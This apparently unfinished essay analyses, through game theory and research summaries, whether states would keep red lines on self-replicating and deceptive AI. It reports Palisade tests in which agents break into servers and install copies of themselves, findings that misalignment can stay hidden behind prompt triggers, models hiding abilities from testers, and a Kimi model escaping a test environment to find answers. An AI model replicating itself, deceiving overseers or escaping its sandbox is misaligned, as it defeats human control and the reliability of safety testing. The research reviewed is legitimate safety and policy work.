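A state gains from holding back when it thinks the risk of losing control outweighs the lead it could win. How high that risk must be depends partly on whether its rival also holds back, because a state gives up more by holding back alone. A simple game between two states shows where the thresholds lie.

### A worked game

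Each state either respects a red line or crosses it, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, nothing changes and each scores 0. If one crosses alone and keeps control of its system, it gains A from its lead, and the other loses B by falling behind. With probability p, the crosser loses control, both states lose L, and the lead is worth nothing.

If both states cross, neither gains a lead, and either could cause a disaster by losing control. Each keeps control with probability 1−p, so both keep it with probability (1−p)², and at least one loses it with probability 1−(1−p)².

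If the rival holds back, a state that crosses the line has an expected score of (1−p)A − pL, while a state that also holds back gets 0. Crossing is better only if (1−p)A is larger than pL, which means p is below A/(A+L).

If the rival crosses, the state's expected loss from holding back is (1−p)B + pL, because the state falls behind if the rival keeps control and shares the disaster if the rival doesn't. If the state crosses too, it avoids falling behind but adds a second chance of disaster, so its expected loss is [1−(1−p)²]L, which equals pL + p(1−p)L. Since pL appears in both, crossing is better only if p(1−p)L is less than (1−p)B, which means p < B/L.

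This example uses invented values, A = 10, B = 30 and L = 90, to keep the arithmetic easy. They describe states that mind falling behind three times as much as they value getting ahead, and mind losing control three times as much as falling behind. A state then does better by crossing alone only if p is below 10%, and by following a crosser only if p is below 33%. The table gives each state's expected score at three levels of risk.

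| Chance of losing control (p) | Crossing alone | Holding back while the rival crosses | Both crossing | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | −33 | −8.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | −42 | −32.4 | Assurance game |
| 40% | −30 | −54 | −57.6 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

At 5%, each state does better by crossing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. At 20%, a state does worse by crossing alone, but it should cross if it expects its rival to. At 40%, a state would hold back even if it were certain its rival would cross, so it would not need an agreement.

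In the assurance game, a state's best choice also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. With these numbers, a state that puts the risk at 12% should hold back only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will. At 20% it needs roughly even odds, and at 30% one chance in ten is enough. People who call loss-of-control red lines safety agreements imply that governments' risk estimates fall within this range. That claim is much safer near the top of the range than near the bottom, where a little suspicion can start a race.

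The value of the lead matters as much as the risk. If self-copying systems were nearly useless, so that A was only 1, a state would no longer gain by crossing alone once the risk reached about 1%. The harm from falling behind matters too. If B were only 5, each state would want to be the only one to cross at risks between about 6% and 10%. Game theorists call this situation "chicken", and a government in it may rush to cross first to force its rival to back down.

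### When the states judge the risk differently

In practice, each government acts on its own estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe. Expert estimates vary so widely that two honest governments could easily end up on opposite sides of a threshold.

Suppose one state believes the risk is 5% and the other believes it is 20%. The less worried state will cross whatever its rival does. The more worried state would keep a pact with a partner that shared its fears, but it can work out that this partner will cross. By its own estimate, it would then lose 42 by holding back and 32.4 by crossing, so it crosses too. The pact fails, although each state estimates that it would have been better off if both had kept it. More trust would not have saved the pact, because the more worried state correctly predicted that its rival would cross.

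More fear on one side does not help either. If the worried state put the risk at 40%, it would hold back, but the other would cross, expecting to gain 5. The worried state would score that outcome at −54.

The less worried state also has a reason to lie. If it can persuade a partner who puts the risk at 20% that it is just as afraid, the partner will hold back and the less worried state can cross the line alone, scoring +5 instead of −8.8. A government planning to cross would also make official statements about shared danger, so those statements are weak evidence.

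Sometimes, though, states only think they disagree. Two governments might both put the risk at 20% while each thinks the other puts it at 5%. Both would then cross the line for no good reason. President Trump's public dismissals of AI risk could give Beijing this impression of the United States, whatever American officials think in private. Talks can correct this kind of mistake, but they help much less with a real difference of opinion. Only new evidence about the danger, or a change in what the less worried state stands to gain, can resolve that.

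Researchers who build formal models of the race have paid little attention to this problem. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the American research organisation RAND, presents one of the clearest models. It assumes that both countries perceive the risks and benefits in the same way, and lists differing perceptions for future work. The May 2026 paper on a superintelligence moratorium, discussed below, does the same.

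### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many who want the United States to race for advanced AI assume that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the scores that this view implies. If both states refrain from racing, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters.

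Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that order. They argue that racing raises the risk of several catastrophes, including an AI takeover and a war to stop a rival from winning. They also argue that the winner might not gain complete dominance. Finally, they dispute the assumption that the rival will race regardless, because one country's restraint can influence the other's.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and if states put survival first, then racing risks war and loss of control. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game.

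In the worked game, either camp could be right, depending on p. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses careful or accelerated development, and exactly one develops AGI first. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

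The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 − x) times the value of being first instead of second. If that value is 100 and x is 20%, for example, the threshold for c is 30. Below 30, fear of the danger is too weak to stop a country from accelerating against a careful rival. Above 30, joint caution is stable, but so is a joint race.

This model has no equivalent of the 40% row. The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate loses nothing by joining in and will not hold back alone, however much it fears the outcome. In the worked game, a second country crossing the line adds further danger. This seems more realistic for loss of control, because each laboratory's system could escape separately.

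Abraham and colleagues also model a race that runs over many rounds, with smaller rewards along the way. Joint caution is easier to sustain in this version if careful development brings large interim rewards and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root found that adding risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

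Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, address a ban more directly. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it as safe as possible. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a state that pauses and still gets there first causes none. A safe win scores 1, and a safe loss scores less, depending on how much the winner takes. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which may be larger than 1. They fix the probability of catastrophe and vary C, whereas the worked game does the reverse, but both results depend on how the expected loss from catastrophe compares with the prize.

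The paper's formulas show how much states must fear losing control for a pact to hold. When two evenly matched states compete in a winner-take-all contest where a small lead counts for a lot, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below that ratio, both race. A state would pause alone only if the ratio were about 8.9. Between the two values, the states are in an assurance game, which the paper calls the world of Trust.

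The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. If the loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. It falls by about the same amount if the winner still takes everything but the outcome of the race depends twice as much on chance. So a government that thinks second place is tolerable, or doubts that superintelligence is within reach, would favour a pause at a much lower level of fear.

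Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more afraid, which would bring a stable pause closer. Most of their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024, and it is a poor guide to what leaders in Washington or Beijing now believe. Two of the co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation is no reason to doubt the algebra, but it does justify a closer look at the choice of 15%, which the paper bases on expert surveys whose answers shift with the wording of the question.

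Which game governments are in also depends on what each thinks the other is already doing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, and if Washington's view of the risk puts it in the assurance game, the United States would start a race by acting on the mistaken belief that China was already racing.

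### The state that is behind

So far both states have been equally strong. When one has a lead, the laggard may be harder to bring into a pact. Suppose the leader in Roussel and colleagues' contest would win nine times out of ten if both paused. It would be willing to pause even against a racing rival once losing control was about as bad as winning was good. The laggard would keep racing until losing control was about 3.7 times as bad as winning was good. Between those values, the leader holds back and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

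*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, reaches a similar result with a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a new technology, and in each round each can wait or deploy a version of it. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so it carries the greatest risk. A state that reaches full knowledge can deploy the technology safely. Winning scores 0, a shared disaster scores −1, and losing scores somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the two states are.

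A state that is behind and has little chance of winning waits. One that is close enough to win by cutting corners, and hostile enough to its rival to care a lot about losing, takes the gamble. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can compete just as well with a system it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners far behind give up and runners level with the leader may not risk being caught cheating, but runners a little behind can win only by cutting corners. They also found a middle range in which each state refrains from the riskiest deployments only if it expects the other to do so, which is the assurance game again.

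They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can make a disaster more likely, because states that had been too frightened to deploy it now go ahead. This complicates the case for rivals sharing safety research. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy their most powerful version when the chance of disaster each time is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both avoid deploying it, and the overall danger is lower.

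The same thing happens in the worked game. If research cut p from 20% to 5%, the states would abandon a pact that had kept the chance of disaster at zero and start a race with a nearly 10% chance of disaster. If research cut p to 1%, they would still race, but the chance of disaster would be only about 2%.

Better safety methods could tempt states to start running dangerous systems, which complicates Sheehan's plan for the United States and China to exchange such methods. The plan is safest where states already run these systems, because better safety then reduces the risk without creating that temptation. Stafford and colleagues make the same exception, and they don't conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

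A reluctant state might also accept compensation for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement, but if the rewards of being ahead are large, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the laggard could instead compensate a leader who would rather keep racing. Sheehan, who rules out bargaining over safety, would reject either deal.

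### Staying in a pact

In the worked game, each state makes a single secret choice. A real pact would last for years, and a state that cheated would have to consider how soon the other would notice. Aarne and Petrie, who study AI chips that could report or limit their own use, modeled that decision.

Each of the two states scores 1 if both keep the pact. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and an open race follows. The race may end in a catastrophe, which scores 0 for both. Otherwise one state wins and the other scores 0. A state will keep the pact as long as the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheater's chance of winning, is less than 1.

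In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. They think a good monitoring system could detect cheating early enough to make such an advantage very unlikely. If the other side responds quickly, the cheater's chance should stay close to 50%.

With winning worth 1.5, fear of catastrophe alone would deter a state that was certain to win the race only if the risk were above 33%. (The paper gives a different formula for this cut-off, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.) At a 10% risk, the pact also depends on early detection.

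The pact is fragile if winning is worth more. When it is worth twice as much as keeping the pact, a state that cheats needs only a 56% chance of winning, which even a short head start might provide. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating a loss to a rival as equal to a catastrophe also makes the pact look stronger than it is. If losing were worth half as much as keeping the pact, the 74% chance of winning needed in their example would fall to about 61%.

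The same calculation applies to joining a pact. A state with a large lead starts with better odds, so it may refuse a pact that it would have kept if it had joined earlier.

### Does it help to know more about the rival?

Stein proposed information as the remedy for an assurance game, and Sheehan hopes that better information will calm the race. Some of the formal models suggest the opposite.

In the earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and must race, choosing only how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care equals its chance of avoiding disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's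 safe win at 1 minus the teams' "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is therefore never worse than disaster.

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams or giving them more knowledge of capabilities usually does too. For two teams with the greatest enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both.

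A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also cut corners. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity between the teams is low and care has a large effect on speed. Complete ignorance is always safest, but no government can choose it because laboratories know much about their own models.

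*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes one assumption of the older model, in which the highest score always wins. In the new model, a small lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount called decisiveness. When decisiveness is high, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues found for bitter rivals. When it is lower, public knowledge is safer, because states that see a wide gap stop competing and states that see a narrow one gain less by cutting corners.

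They illustrate the value of openness with the race for long-range missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed the build-up. But the example concerns the number of missiles more than careless engineering, so it supports the model only loosely.

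They also considered the case where the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better than one where only the winner's system is dangerous, because rival laboratories run their systems at the same time.

Roussel and colleagues side with Armstrong. They expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier to sustain, though they have not modelled it. Abraham and colleagues want more openness, arguing that cooperation will work only if the United States and China can share information, agree on the danger and check each other's compliance.

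Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different information. The warnings are about knowing how capable a rival is, while Abraham and colleagues are mostly interested in how dangerous the rival thinks racing is and whether it is holding back. In the worked game, a state at 20% needs the second kind of information. Learning that its rival's models are nearly as good as its own would not help it decide.

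In practice, it is hard to show restraint without revealing capability. If a Chinese laboratory showed American officials that its new model could copy itself in a test, and that it had therefore kept the model offline, this would be evidence of restraint. It would also reveal how advanced the model was, and an American official who had thought China was a year behind might decide that there was no time to be careful. Showing only that the model was offline would reveal less, but it would also be less reassuring, because the Americans could not tell whether the laboratory had given up anything valuable.

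## Does giving up self-replicating or deceptive AI cost a state power?

A state gives up little by renouncing AI that escapes its control or lies to its own officials. It gives up more if the ban also covers AI it wants, such as systems that can hack on their own or mislead an enemy. Showing that a model complies may weaken a state more than the ban itself, because tests take time and their results reveal secrets. In the worked game, the risk a state would accept depended partly on the value of a lead, so these losses affect whether restraint is worthwhile.

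### Why replication makes a poor weapon

Suppose an army releases an AI agent that breaks into enemy computers, installs a copy of itself on each and leaves the copies to carry on. In the tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the American group Palisade Research, each successful copy had a full set of the model's weights and needed no connection to the machine it came from. Anyone who wanted to stop such a program would have to find and disable every copy.

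A government that used self-replicating or deceptive AI as a weapon could sign a ceasefire and be unable to make the AI observe it. That makes the weapon hard to use for coercion because, as Schelling argued, a threat needs a believable promise to stop.

The program could also spread in the country that released it. It needs servers with powerful graphics processors, and the countries with the largest AI industries have most of them, so an American or Chinese agent would find many suitable machines in its own country. Ordinary self-spreading programs have already harmed their makers' own side. In June 2017, NotPetya, a destructive program that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company.

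Every captured machine would also give the enemy's technicians a complete copy of the model. A government that used its best model would therefore hand over one of its most valuable secrets. If it used a model that anyone can download, it would keep the secret but gain little advantage, because its enemy could build the same weapon.

A state also doesn't need self-replication to run many agents, because it can start as many as its own computers will support. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over the internet, without moving their weights there.

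### What a state would still lose

A defender can stop an agent that works over a network connection by cutting the connection, but a copy installed inside the enemy's network would keep running. During a war in which its owner could no longer send it instructions, it could go on collecting information, or return after the defender had cleaned some of the machines. Palisade's researchers think state-aligned hacking groups have reasons to want this capability, including spying, sabotage and evading sanctions.

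Replication also lets an agent run on stolen computers. This matters little to a government with plenty of chips, but more to one that is short of them because of export controls or sanctions. North Korea could therefore lose more from a ban than the United States. But few servers connected to the internet have suitable processors, and their owners have good reason to guard them.

The danger a weapon poses to its owner has not always stopped governments from using it. If the Russian military did release NotPetya, it accepted a weapon it could not control. It may also have misjudged how far the program would spread, but it could make the same mistake again.

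The largest potential loss comes from the overlap between self-replication and hacking. To copy a model to a foreign server, an agent must find a weakness, get in, move files and set up software, and a military hacking unit wants an agent that can do all of that. A ban on only the last steps would leave most of the unit's work unaffected, but a ban on all the skills would take away a tool that both governments probably regard as essential.

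The United States and China would probably lose little from a narrow ban on self-replicating AI. Such a weapon is most useful on networks its operators cannot reach, and hardly any of those networks could run it yet. This could change as capable models shrink and suitable processors become common.

### What the replication tests measured

The tests differ in how much help the researchers gave, so their scores do not form a single series.

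| Test | What the models had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, December 2024 | Start a second working copy of themselves, with no break-in | 50% and 90% of trials, for two open-weight models |
| Fudan University, 2025 | Copy themselves to a machine they could already use | 70%, for a smaller open-weight model |
| RepliBench, UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Complete 86 separate tasks in 20 groups | Better than even odds of one success in ten attempts, in 15 of the 20 groups, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
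| Palisade, May 2026, open-weight models | Break into a server and install a working copy of themselves | 0% to 33%, for four models |
| Palisade, May 2026, closed models | Break into a server and install a working copy of another model | 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, 33% for GPT-5.4 |

The first Fudan study drew attention because it showed that fairly ordinary models could copy themselves. Those models already had access to everything they needed to do so.

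RepliBench has separate tasks for obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark devoted to self-replication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the other tasks. No run combined the tasks, so a high score did not show that a model could replicate from start to finish.

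Palisade's researchers tested breaking in and copying together. They gave an agent the address of a server with one planted weakness and no other defences, and told it to get in and install a working copy. Success rates rose quickly between generations of closed models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of runs. Stronger models have come out since.

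These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time, and one of the open-weight Qwen models refused 62% of the time. Refusals would not protect anyone from a state that wanted such a weapon, because a model's owner can train it not to refuse.

In another experiment, an open-weight model given a single instruction broke into a second machine and installed itself there, and the copy attacked the next machine. The chain spanned four machines on three continents and ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

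Even when an AI can copy itself in a chain, the number of copies grows only if each one produces more than one successor on average. In a separate set of runs with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the original to 9% for its copies and 6% for copies of those copies. At 6%, a copy would have to attack about 17 equally easy targets, on average, to produce one successor. Real servers are harder to break into, and the researchers did not test whether agents could find suitable ones unaided.

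Strategically, the scores matter less than who can achieve them. Every model that copied itself in these tests is free to download, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware, so a state that held back would not be giving up a monopoly. It would still face criminals who had replicating agents, and would want to study such agents to defend itself. A state would therefore lose far more under a pact that banned this research than under one that banned releasing the agents.

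### Does "without human approval" leave the useful part allowed?

The self-replication example in the Global Call requires only human authorisation, so a state could keep its weapon as long as an officer had ordered the copying. It would rule out only unauthorised copying, which militaries don't want anyway. A state would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting it, but would also get almost no protection from an authorised program that gets out of hand.

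Under the Beijing wording, replication also requires human assistance, which nobody can give once the connection is lost. The ban therefore covers the one situation in which replication offers a state something that ordinary hacking does not. If the state gives up as little as it seems to, the stricter wording is worth having.

Neither wording would stop engineers who feared an attack on a data centre from copying a government's own models to another one.

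The words "able to" in the Beijing statement would require states to give up useful systems, because a good software agent acquires the skills to replicate itself in the course of ordinary work. Developers have not treated this ability as a reason to stop. Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate on their own. In 2024 Anthropic demoted the ability to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself trigger those safeguards, and the 2026 version of the policy dropped it from the thresholds for them, according to Palisade's paper. OpenAI moved replication into a research category that no longer holds up releases.

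A state would give up less under a rule that restricts what a model can reach. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, and customers have no access to the weights. The agents in Palisade's tests could not reach their own weights, so the researchers gave them a different model to install. Customers lose nothing from this barrier, but it depends on the developer's security, and OpenAI's own agents got past some of that security in July.

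Open-weight models have no such barrier. Anyone can download the weights, including an agent looking for a copy of itself, and in some of Palisade's runs the agents did this without any prompting. A strict replication line might therefore end the open release of capable models. Chinese companies publish the strongest of these, so a treaty with such a line would hurt China's industry more than America's.

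A state that accepted the separate Beijing line on cyberattacks would give up most of the military value discussed here, so accepting the replication line as well would take away little more. If it accepted only the replication line, it could keep its autonomous hacking systems as long as they ran on its own machines.

### Misleading overseers and misleading an enemy

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception more broadly than the red lines do, as any output that leads someone to a false belief and to an action that serves the system's objectives. This covers both a model that hides a fault from its developer and a model that feeds false reports to an enemy headquarters. A ban on deceiving developers and a ban on deceiving enemies would differ greatly in how much power a state gives up.

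No commander wants an AI system that misleads its own operators, because an officer who asks whether a targeting system is working needs a true answer. Qi (2026) notes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that Pentagon rules require autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that Beijing has repeatedly called for military AI to stay under human control. A system that misled its operators would defeat both policies. By accepting this part of the red line, each government would forbid something it says it does not want.

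The one exception is that a state planning to cheat on a pact could use a model that hid its abilities from foreign inspectors. Some models have already hidden their abilities in laboratory tests. A company might also like a model that hid its abilities from the company's regulator. One of the more important details of a treaty would be whether foreign inspectors count as regulators under the Beijing line.

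Governments are eager for the second kind, which is used against enemies. Armies have always tried to mislead their opponents, and Qi, who teaches at Peking University, expects governments to use AI to make false audio, video and news that disrupt a rival's public opinion and decisions. Qi adds that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI. Governments would resist giving up AI-assisted deception of enemies as much as they would resist giving up camouflage.

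The Beijing line does not prohibit such deception, so in principle a state could accept the line without losing military power. That holds only if a government can have a model that misleads the enemy but is honest with its own side. Researchers have studied a closely related question for two years.

### Does training a model to misbehave spread?

Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on examples of insecure computer code, and the model then unexpectedly gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The finding appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

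Training a model on wrong answers in one subject can also make it less honest in other situations. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models on wrong answers in mathematics, medicine or coding, then tested whether the models would contradict what they had earlier said was true when pressured to lie. One model scored 56.9 on an honesty test after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. Medical data had a similar effect, but on another test the model trained on wrong mathematics did not become less honest.

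Very little bad data could be enough to make a model less honest. Mixing 1% wrong medical answers into ordinary training data cut honesty by a quarter in one model but by only 8% in another.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. Deception rose in all eight models and was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. For most of the datasets, they also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and those models showed almost no change. The effect therefore came from the bad answers rather than the extra training.

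Each score is the change in a model's behavior as a share of the room it had left to get worse. Google's Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 on deception and hardly at all on anything else. A shift of that size would take a model that deceived in half of the test cases to about 71% of them. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any measure, possibly because the training method reached fewer of its parts. The test questions concern deception in general, and few involve deceiving a model's own overseers.

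*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument that it is easier to train a model to misbehave broadly than narrowly. If so, a state that wanted a model to lie for only one purpose would have to counteract the model's tendency to generalise.

### Can engineers keep the useful lie and remove the rest?

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a method that seemed to do this by adding to the training examples a sentence that instructs the model to be malicious. The bad behaviour then counts as following an instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. When the sentence was removed after training, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, but the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. This result would suit a ministry that wanted to deceive only its enemies.

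*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem was often still there but hidden. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When the prompt mentioned somebody bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, it gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time.

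Training on insecure code produced a stronger version of the effect. When one in five training examples was insecure code and the rest were harmless conversation, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary test, but 22.3% of the time when the researchers asked it to lay out its answer as code. Training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect. Inoculation did not remove it either, and an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered it.

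This failure would be especially serious for a military user. A model trained to lie to hostile questioners about troop movements might behave perfectly in peacetime tests, then lie again when an inspector, or a general who doubted a report, asked it sharp questions about troop movements.

Newer methods reduce the spread of misbehaviour beyond the training subject but don't end it. In tests on risky advice, the technique in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) lowered the rate of misbehaviour outside the subject from 41% to 17%. It also lowered the rate within the subject from 49% to 21%, so a state that wanted misbehaviour only within that subject would lose more than half of it.

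But a state may not need to train a model to deceive, because many models will write a false message when told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares lying on instruction with lying for advantage, and finds that models that readily lie on instruction do not necessarily lie for advantage. An intelligence officer can decide on a lie to tell an enemy and have an otherwise honest model draft it, translate it and produce the matching video, without the model hiding anything from the officer.

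This gives a government most of what it would want from AI in deceiving an enemy, and the red line on deception does not prohibit it. The harder case is an agent that has to keep up a false identity for weeks and invent new lies without supervision. Training for that is much closer to the experiments that went wrong. None of those experiments trained a model to fool a military opponent, so we can only guess how much the deception would spread beyond its intended target. Still, the evidence gives a defence ministry its own reason to avoid such training.

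Chen and colleagues are much more pessimistic, calling it impossible to remove deception from an advanced system "without damaging the model's core intelligence". If that were true, an honest model would always be a weaker one, and the red line on deception would weaken a state more than any other term of a pact. But the survey offers this as a general picture of how deception and intelligence are entangled, and elsewhere it treats honesty as something a model can learn. A ban on misleading overseers also doesn't require removing the ability to deceive, just as a person can know how to lie and still tell an auditor the truth.

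### Moonshot's measured sacrifice

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare measurement of how much ability a developer gave up for safety. During training, its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had become good at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, attributes this ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed, where a model practises and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

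Moonshot then tested two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in real software, allowing three attempts at each flaw. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model solved 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

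So the restraint lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what the model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. It also moved Moonshot from above DeepSeek to below it on this test. The released model stayed close to the best on a demanding test of coding agents, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot did not publish the full version's score on that test, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the restraint hurt general coding.

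Moonshot lost little partly because removing the data did so little to limit the model's hacking ability. A model that solves 81% of such tasks is still a capable attacker, because it keeps the skills it learned from general coding. A government that wanted a model unable to hack would have to remove much more, and might lose useful coding ability as well. The same overlap is why the words "able to" in the replication red line would require a state to give up so much.

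Moonshot's main concern was that it gives its models away and did not want them to extend the limits of what attackers can do. It pointed out that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. It also had an awkward incident to consider, since Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up the answers online.

This does not restrain China. Moonshot trained the more capable version, and a Chinese agency could ask for it or train its own. A company can make its public product safer while its government keeps the dangerous ability in reserve. The 9.5 points are a fair estimate of what a state loses by withholding some hacking ability from the public, but a poor guide to what it would lose by giving that ability up.

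### The cost of showing compliance

A government might readily accept both red lines but still resent the requirements that come with them. Under the Beijing statement, developers would have to show convincingly that their models will not cross the lines, through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof.

Testing for replication takes fairly little time and few people. Palisade's six researchers ran more than 1,000 trials, and a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Governments have also assessed a new model quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. British and American officials tested its hacking abilities and published their findings before the weights came out, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment was preliminary and covered only one ability, but it took less than two weeks.

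Showing that a model does not deceive its overseers is harder. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on wrong mathematics scored zero on the eight questions that researchers normally use, even though deception had risen by 0.31 on the team's own measure. Adding questions may not help, because the tester has to guess which words bring out the behaviour, as the fishing-trip result shows. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* reports that one form of training made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. An audit that only counted lies would have missed that change.

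If no test can settle the question, a demand for convincing proof could hold a model back indefinitely. Even a three-month delay could leave a laboratory a generation behind a rival that did not wait, in self-replication and every other skill. Claude Opus 4.5 installed a working copy in 16% of Palisade's runs, and the model that Anthropic released three months later did so in 81%. A company would lose far more by waiting than by giving up self-replicating agents, which it had never planned to sell.

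Safety work also takes money and staff from other research. The Beijing signatories asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Any laboratory that did so alone would make slower progress in its other research.

Disclosure is another burden, though American companies already bear some of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes a California law that requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. A treaty requiring the same descriptions would add little to their burden, but one requiring test results would add a good deal, because the results would also reveal how capable the models are.

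Disclosure would be hardest for the armed forces. A company can describe the safeguards around a product that everyone knows it has, but a defense ministry covered by the same rule would have to explain to its main rival how it contains hacking agents that it may never have admitted to owning.

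## Have states run catastrophic risks for an advantage before?

States have run grave risks even for weapons they hardly needed. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, although officials on both sides of the Cold War doubted their military value. So governments may still pursue a self-replicating AI system even though it would make a poor weapon. In other cases, governments accepted a danger because they thought doing so made them safer.

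### Germ weapons after the ban

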